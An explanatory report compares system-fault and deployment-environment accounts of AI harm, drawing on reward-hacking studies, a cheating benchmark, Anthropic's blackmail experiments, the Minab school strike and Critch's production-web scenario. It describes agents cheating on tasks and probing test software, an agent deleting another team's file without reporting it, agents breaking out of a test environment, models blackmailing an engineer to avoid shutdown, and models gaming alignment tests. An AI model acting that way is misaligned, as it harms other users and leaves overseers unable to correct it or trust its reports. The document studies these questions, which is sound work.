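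The most important question for the system-fault view is whether models that learn to cheat on some tasks also cheat on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested this with a set of small text tasks and found that cheating carried over to new ones. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment. If these findings hold, a careless check on a database exercise could affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

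### Different models in the same setting

Different models do not behave much alike in the same surroundings, which suggests that the surroundings do not explain most bad behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data.

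Faisal reports that the scenarios run in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent was supposed to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

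| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, yet one cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%, so the difference must come from the systems. Differences between companies don't fully explain the gap, since Google's two models in the table are 55 percentage points apart. An office choosing an agent could reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model and changing nothing else.

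The exact ranking is less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. The averages also don't distinguish a narrow weakness from something closer to a general disposition to cheat. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A low score also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other respects. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

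More importantly, a test with fixed scenarios cannot measure how much the scenarios matter, just as a study of Rose's imagined population, in which everyone smokes, could not show the effect of smoking. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios make cheating easy, that could account for much of the cheating without affecting the ranking.

Measuring the effect of an AI system's surroundings requires changing them, as Vaid (2026) did in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of them cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. So models can differ greatly from each other in one setting while a single model also behaves very differently across settings.

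Almost all models cheat in some conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated when given ordinary instructions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute also cheated. The comparison between models still holds, but these results make it less likely that the problem is limited to a few bad products.

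### Agents that get around restrictions

Removing the office agent's permission to delete records is safer than telling it not to delete them, but a capable enough agent might find the password to another account or persuade an employee to restore the permission. Whether the restriction works then depends partly on whether the agent tries to get around it.

Kouremetis found that stricter instructions, with explicit warnings that cheating meant failure, cut the rate at which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the software that ran the test, and four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went further and broke out of a test environment to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

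An agent's surroundings also include people. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Gibbs reports Christiano's view that an AI system working against a company or government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was at fault or the authorities were abusing it. The system could therefore influence human oversight.

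How much weight this argument deserves depends on how capable the agent is. Today's restrictions can work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts in the test environment cut cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which suggests that their good behaviour depended partly on being able to find an honest solution. The argument therefore shows that restrictions should not be the only protection against a capable agent, but it gives no reason to drop them.

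### Repairing a model through training

The system-fault view has limited practical use if developers cannot correct the faults they find. Anthropic tested a correction for a failure it had found in its own Claude 4 models and in other companies' models. In a fictional scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave different kinds of additional training to earlier Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then measured how often the models chose the unethical option in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

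| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals that also gave ethical reasons (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| More refusals with reasons (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

After training on examples of an assistant refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, the model still did it in 15% of cases. Adding reasons to the examples worked much better. Examples of an assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although they looked nothing like the test. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, broader audit.

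The quality of the advice seems to have mattered more than its subject. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

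Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent in an unfamiliar, dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included much science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

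This fault differs from the one Christiano describes. The model resorted to blackmail because safety training had failed to prepare it for the situation, not because rewards had taught it to. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating. Christiano told Patel that better grading should help with that problem for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, under control.

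Anthropic's own researchers have since given a less encouraging assessment. Jack Lindsey, writing for the team that studies Claude's inner workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts agree on more than it may appear. Training on near-copies of the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, which is the kind of narrow change Lindsey describes. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The order of training can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after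 identical final training, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

But Lindsey was writing seven months after Anthropic published the more successful methods, which it had applied to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests the methods had not solved the general problem. The experiments are good evidence that a developer can repair a particular fault at its source, but much weaker evidence that it can make a model behave well everywhere.

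It is also hard to know whether a repair has worked. Companies report results on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may only have taught the models to game those tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder to rule out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring in training and real use, and with audits that look for failures. Relying on test scores resembles the problem that produced reward hacking, because a score is again standing in for the behaviour that people want.

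### Faults without a single location

A neural network may have no single faulty part, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. *The prion theory of artificial intelligence* argues that alignment researchers are therefore wrong to look for danger in one component. This would be a serious objection if the system-fault view required every fault to have a specific location.

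A fault in an AI system can be a property of the whole network, so locating the risk in the system does not require finding a faulty part. Gray Swan can measure how often a model cheats without looking inside it. The blackmail case is a clearer example, because the researchers blamed something missing from the model's training. Pellagra was also caused by something missing, in that case from the diet, and a better diet cured it. Similarly, Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail without first finding which part of the network was responsible.

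The view does need the fault to stay with the model when its surroundings change. The evidence for this is mixed, since a different name made Claude Sonnet 4 behave worse and a teammate's example led Vaid's mostly honest agents to cheat. If every bad response to circumstances counts as a fault, including those agents' copying of a bad example, then every harm that involves an AI system proves the system-fault view, and no evidence could count against it. A stricter standard would call a bad response a fault only if another model, or the same model after retraining, does better in the same circumstances. The blackmail and the cheating by the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's table both meet that standard.

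A repair is still harder to verify when the fault cannot be located. Engineers can inspect a cracked part before and after they repair it, but a developer who cannot point to the fault in a model has to infer from the model's behaviour that it is gone. Baum warns that an agent may learn to obey safety rules only in situations that resemble its alignment training. Such an agent could pass every test that resembled that training and still ignore the warning in the office.

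## The case for locating the risk in how AI is deployed

The environment view starts from the observation that the same behaviour by an AI system can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. If the setting makes the difference, studying the model will often not reveal whether it is safe, and improving it may not prevent the harm. Researchers who study AI misuse and investigators of industrial accidents reached this conclusion separately and for different reasons.

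### Phishing emails and ordinary emails

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example in *AI safety is not a model property* is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to make people open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails to particular people. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click a link, and a colleague might honestly send the same words. The email is phishing because of the web page behind the link, which an attacker doesn't need to show the model. The model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

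Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, and the requests all look alike. A model that refused them all would block 9,999 legitimate emails for each fraudulent one. Refusing makes sense only if one phishing email does more harm than 9,999 legitimate emails do good. Further training would not help the model identify the fraudster, because the request does not contain the necessary information. An email scanner can check where a link in the email leads, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model.

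Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a weapon-maker would ask a model concerns ordinary laboratory work, although the model could still refuse the few questions that only a weapon-maker would ask. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

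Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Another exception is reproducing memorised copyrighted material. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as well. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented, so these images were not an exception. They corrected the essay, but added that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, because it burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails would.

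That correction concedes much of what Cullen O'Keefe argued in his May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. His point that some safety measures belong in the model is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. A model that refuses all nude images prevents some abuse, even though it has no information about consent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are and where developers should focus their effort.

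The essay acknowledges that it offers less help with accidents, which it does not analyse in full. It also sets aside harm from relying on flawed legal or medical advice, where it says studying the model does make sense. In the phishing case, an attacker deliberately keeps the decisive information from the model, whereas nobody hid the danger from the office agent.

### Agents that see more of their surroundings

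In early 2024 most people used language models through a chat window, but an agent in 2026 may read an inbox, browse the web and run code. If a fraudster asks one agent to build a fake login page, write the email and send it to 500 people, the agent has enough evidence to recognise the fraud. It can refuse without turning away many honest users, so the phishing argument is much weaker for tasks that one agent carries out from start to finish.

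The argument still holds where the attacker controls what each agent receives. A fraudster can ask one agent for the login page and another for the email, or claim to be testing a company's staff with its permission. Honest security testers make the same claim, and an agent often cannot check it. The company that hosts the model can judge better because its analysts can review hundreds of requests from one account, even after an attack has come to light. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building the judgement into the model. This review does not work for a model that the fraudster has downloaded.

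Learning more about the context of an accident tends to shift the explanation toward the AI system. The office agent had been warned of the risk when it went ahead, so ignorance of the risk can't explain its decision, although it may have had no way to find out that there was no backup. Agents can also misinterpret information they have access to. Claude Code could inspect the folders before it deleted 48,000 files, but it misread their boundary.

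A fault in an AI system can stay hidden until the system is deployed. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. But in hospitals the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they acted, when that information was not yet available.

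Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly in medicine, but it is also evidence about where the risk comes from. Testing the tool away from the ward gave the wrong answer, as one would expect on the environment view. But the mistake was in how the developers had trained the model, so the tool would have had the same fault in every hospital, and changing a hospital's routines would not have corrected it.

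### How safety engineers explain accidents

Safety engineers were studying accidents in context long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that an engineer assessing a self-driving car considers the road layout, speed limits and weather where it will drive. Researchers working on the most capable AI models typically study dangers that do not depend on a specific use, such as a model evading human control. McDermid and colleagues call the first kind of work "downstream" and the second "upstream".

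Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed an influential theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, because it showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but nobody had planned for all of them happening at once.

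In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such disasters to the interactive complexity and tight coupling of the whole plant. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually where both properties are strong, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions.

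An agent that can delete 48,000 files in 103 seconds is tightly coupled to the files. A rule that holds every deletion for a day before it becomes final would loosen the coupling without changing the model.

Perrow probably overstated how inevitable accidents are. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents for the amount of risky work they do. The researchers attributed much of this safety to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Their work is a good objection to Perrow but gives little support to the system-fault view, since these organisations owed their safety to how people worked together.

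James Reason, a British psychologist, made a related argument to doctors in "Human error: models and management" (2000). If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, a hospital taking what Reason called the person approach blames forgetfulness or carelessness and responds with discipline, retraining or another written procedure. A hospital taking the system approach expects people to make mistakes and examines why its defences did not catch this one. Reason compared errors to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, but which will keep coming until someone drains the swamps where they breed. The swamps stood for conditions such as understaffing, time pressure and badly designed equipment, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident. Reason's "system" is the hospital, so his system approach is close to the environment view, despite its name.

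Reason's argument only partly applies to AI. He assumed that managers can change working conditions but not human nature. Developers can change a model, as Anthropic did when it reduced blackmail through training, and the change reaches every copy. Reason was also thinking of people who make accidental mistakes. A tired nurse does not look for gaps in the hospital's checks, but some of the agents that Kouremetis tested probed the software that was testing them. Reason's point about conditions still holds for the office, where retraining the agent would not create a backup.

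Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that explanations of this kind still rely too much on things going wrong in sequence. She points to accidents in which every part worked as specified, such as the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt probably produced a brief signal like the one for landing. The software then shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were working normally, and the software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring early signals.

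Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A dangerous process needs people, software or rules to keep it within safe limits, and they need accurate feedback to do so. Accidents happen when a controller gives the wrong command, has a mistaken picture of the process, or lacks the information or authority to intervene. This explanation covers accidents caused by broken parts as well, because controllers have to cope with equipment that fails.

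### A hazard analysis of the office agent

Leveson turned this theory into System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers in advance. The office could have used it before giving the agent access to the customer database.

1. The analysts first name the loss they want to avoid and the hazard that could lead to it. Here the loss is the permanent disappearance of customer records. The hazard is that somebody can irreversibly delete the only copy. This gives a rule for the design: nobody can permanently delete a record unless another copy exists.
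2. They then map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The employee gives the agent a task and gets a summary at the end. The agent sends commands to the database and gets its warnings. The IT administrator sets permissions and backups, and hears about the database only when somebody complains.
3. For each controller, they look for commands that would be unsafe. The method has four categories, which the table below applies to the agent and the administrator.
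4. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about and what would prevent it.

| How control can be unsafe | The agent | The administrator |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Does not ask before a permanent deletion | Never sets up a backup |
| An action creates the hazard | Confirms deletion of the only copy | Lets the agent delete anything |
| The timing or order is wrong | Deletes records before checking that they are duplicates | Schedules the first backup for the week after the clean-up |
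| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | Keeps deleting after the duplicates are gone | Leaves the permission in place after the clean-up |

The fourth step produces several possible explanations for a confirmed deletion. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It may have learned in training to treat warnings as obstacles. The employee may have told it not to ask questions. The administrator may have skipped the backup, thinking the vendor was making one.

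The map also shows that the database sends its warning only to the agent, so nobody who would object to the deletion learns of it in time. A search for broken parts could easily miss this problem, because the warning works correctly. The office could have the database warn the administrator too, and wait for the administrator's reply before deleting anything.

The method doesn't estimate how likely each explanation is, so the office can't use it to decide which problem to spend money on first. It also depends on what the analysts think of, and a team that had never heard of Windows directory junctions would probably not have anticipated the deletion of the 48,000 files. Using the method doesn't presuppose the environment view, because the analysis lists system faults, such as an agent having learned to ignore warnings, alongside environmental ones, such as the missing backup.

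### One model in two tutoring programs

Gray Swan gave different models the same scenarios, whereas an experiment in Turkish high schools put one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, into two products. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which nearly a thousand students studied mathematics with one of the products or, for comparison, without AI. The lessons covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

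One product, GPT Base, worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The other, GPT Tutor, had additional instructions meant to protect learning. These included the solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints rather than answers. The students practised with their assigned tool and later took an exam without it. An early abstract, reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives most of the results in the table.

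| Product | Scores in practice, compared with no AI | Scores in the unaided exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The researchers assigned the tools at random, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the results. GPT Base gave students what they asked for. The same replies might have served an engineer checking a calculation well, but these students needed to learn how to do it themselves. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that she worried about students using such tools "as a crutch" and never building basic skills.

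Both products would have looked beneficial from the practice scores alone. Even the 127% gain in practice scores did not lead to better exam results, so a school that judged a tutor by how well students did while using it would have learned little about its effect.

This is strong evidence that a model's safety depends on how people build it into a product, but weaker evidence for the environment view as this report defines it. Instructions count as part of the AI system, so the experiment compared two systems that shared a model, while the students, classrooms and exams stayed the same. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than one way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from withholding answers and how much from giving the model the correct solutions.

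Narayanan and Kapoor cited homework as a case where the model cannot tell whether it should help. GPT Tutor's instructions largely solved that problem by specifying who the model was helping and why. This worked because the people deploying the tutor wanted the students to learn. A student who prefers an answer can open an ordinary chatbot, and no instruction in the school's product can prevent that.

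GPT-4 is now an old model, but the concern remains. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work through which they learn.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In the tutoring experiment, the researchers controlled which product each student used, but investigators of a real disaster have to work out afterward what happened, often by relying on people who have a stake in the answer.

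On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives slightly lower figures. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform that runs on Palantir software.

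The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had for years shown a playground, separate entrances, and walls between the school and the compound. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still carried the old description.

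Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site as a target and that some military staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes's summary of the report, Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said he did not know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. David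 Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believes a person made the final decision in this case. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do.

These accounts can be compatible. Maven could have processed a false record correctly, and an officer could have approved the result after a hurried look. In that case Palantir would be right that its software had not malfunctioned, and Amodei would be right about who made the decision, but Maven would still have helped cause the deaths by quickly moving an old mistake onto a list of targets. Amodei's remark concerns authority and doesn't settle what caused the strike. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has little time, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

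The environment view better explains the reported facts. An outdated database is part of the deployment environment, and a more capable system that relied on the same record might well have recommended the same target. But if Maven had access to the recent images and was supposed to compare them with the record, its failure to do so would be a system fault. The published accounts do not establish whether this was the case.

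Nobody has established publicly whether Claude processed any information about the school, what Maven displayed to the people who approved the strike, or how long they looked at it. It is also unclear whether planners working without Maven would have chosen the same target from the same record. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Until the findings come out, the leading account depends on anonymous officials, and "no evidence" of a software fault may mean only that no evidence has been made public.

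International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69 to 72% of simulated trials run by the testing company Vals AI. The result is a reason to worry about using the model to select targets, but it has also added to the confusion about the February strike. It is not evidence about that strike, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and the trials resembled a video game.

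Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. If he is right, a targeting system could be as accurate as the people it assists and still increase the number of wrongful strikes, because there would be many more strikes.

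### Incidents without a count of uses

Records of AI incidents leave out the occasions on which nothing went wrong, and without those nobody can calculate how much a condition raises the risk. Collecting more cases, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did for incidents involving children, is therefore not a good way to find out whether faulty systems or poor deployment cause more harm.

Suppose office agents deleted important data in 100 recorded cases, and in 90 of them the agent had permission to delete anything. Whether broad permissions are the main danger depends on how common they are among all agents. The table assumes one million agents in use.

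| Share of agents with broad permissions | Incidents per 10,000 agents with broad permissions | Incidents per 10,000 agents with narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.0 |

The list of incidents is the same in both rows, but agents with broad permissions cause incidents nine times as often in the first row and about half as often in the second. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Claude was involved in both deletions that Cross describes, but that may only reflect how many people use it for such work.

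Rates are necessary but may still mislead. The second row could arise because offices restrict mainly the agents that have already caused trouble. John Snow avoided both problems when he compared two London water companies, because he knew how many houses each company supplied and the two companies' customers were neighbours.

Maven is one of the few AI systems for which a rough count of uses is public. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Nobody has published a full count of the mistaken strikes, and even with one, there would be hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with.

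One way around this is to compare the periods before and after the military introduced AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early AI-assisted targeting by US forces in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to AI.

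Some harms hardly appear in incident records. The students who used GPT Base did well during practice, so they had no reason to report a problem. The researchers discovered the harm only because they gave everyone an exam without AI and had a control group that had never used it.

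## Whether harm can arise when no single system is at fault

A more careful agent, narrower permissions or a backup could each have saved the office's records. Other harms are harder to prevent at any one point, because they come from how companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with an example that involves no AI. On one account, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its whole army or none of it, and decide quickly. Waiting while a neighbour mobilised was dangerous even if neither country wanted a war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

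AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its own and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The AI might have done nothing except analyse images correctly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is unclear how plausible this scenario is.

Competition can also lead people to use AI that they know is risky. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage, but an adversary could reason the same way.

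Almost every accident has some structural causes, so structural risk is hard to define as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that limiting the category to risks where such causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague. Harm may still involve carelessness even when no system is faulty. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* thought the post was mainly about disasters that nobody intends but people negligently allow.

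### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between automated companies could end in human extinction. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away.

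Critch's main example, the production web, goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines planning with an ability to use language. Competing companies turn it into software that helps managers run a business.
2. Managers find that the software can do most of their jobs. Companies that keep human managers become slower than their rivals and start to automate too.
3. The most automated companies trade with each other, because they can agree deals faster. Mines, builders, utilities and robot factories eventually supply everything the group needs. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
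4. People get plentiful, cheap goods. The companies stop using ordinary banks, so regulators lose track of their transactions. Competition law offers little help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
5. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them satisfied.
6. People realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. Production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

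Critch wrote three other versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate as well, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. The fastest version takes little more than a year and involves software organisations that trade in a digital currency and give people free houses. Humanity dies out in all four. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which shutting down any one company would not remove.

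The four versions are weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way, since Critch wrote them all to have the same ending. They do show what kind of remedy might be missing. Critch wanted developers to give every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and also wanted governments to reduce the pressure to automate.

### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

Paul Christiano replied under the post that the production web still depends on misaligned AI. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in a company had that goal. Competition might force companies to automate and reinvest most of their income, he argued, but it would not determine what they eventually did with the proceeds. A company that served its shareholders would spend some of the money keeping them alive.

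Christiano also asked why nobody in the story gets a useful warning. An AI chief executive that cared about its board's interests, he argued, would explain where things were heading and ask the board to help avoid it. If machines can still build factories while people run out of oxygen, the machines are working for something other than people. He concluded that the story was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned. Critch's own wording gives this conclusion some support, since it describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training.

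Harm might arise without any single system being at fault if companies that look after people lose to companies that do not. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth rates are proportional to the share reinvested, the group's wealth would grow about 6,900-fold (10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup>) and its share would fall by only about 31%, which makes his argument slightly stronger. His argument does not cover war or the seizure of property, which he considered more obvious ways for competition to cause harm.

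Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a few governments control much of the world economy and have regulated companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. He said honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that they were going to die with everyone else. He thought the governments were few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it, unless AI let small companies or countries catch up with them first.

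Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that boards would knowingly give up some of it. In his revised account, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with its board so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

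The table shows the problem with invented figures for one company's profit.

| | The other company keeps the meetings | The other company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps the meetings | 10 | 4 |
| This company drops them | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does. But if both drop them, each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept them. An honest AI adviser can explain this to its board, but the explanation does not change the payoffs. An enforceable agreement with a fine of 5 for dropping the meetings would change the bottom row to 9 and 2, so each company would earn more by keeping them.

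Critch also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, almost nothing would be left (0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>). This calculation assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them, so it applies only if people have already given up oversight.

Christiano did not accept that the AI chief executive in the revised account was aligned. In his view, a system that satisfies people with each decision while moving away from what they really want is a typical example of misalignment. A week after Critch's story, he published his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. But he presented his as something that might happen if alignment turned out to be hard.

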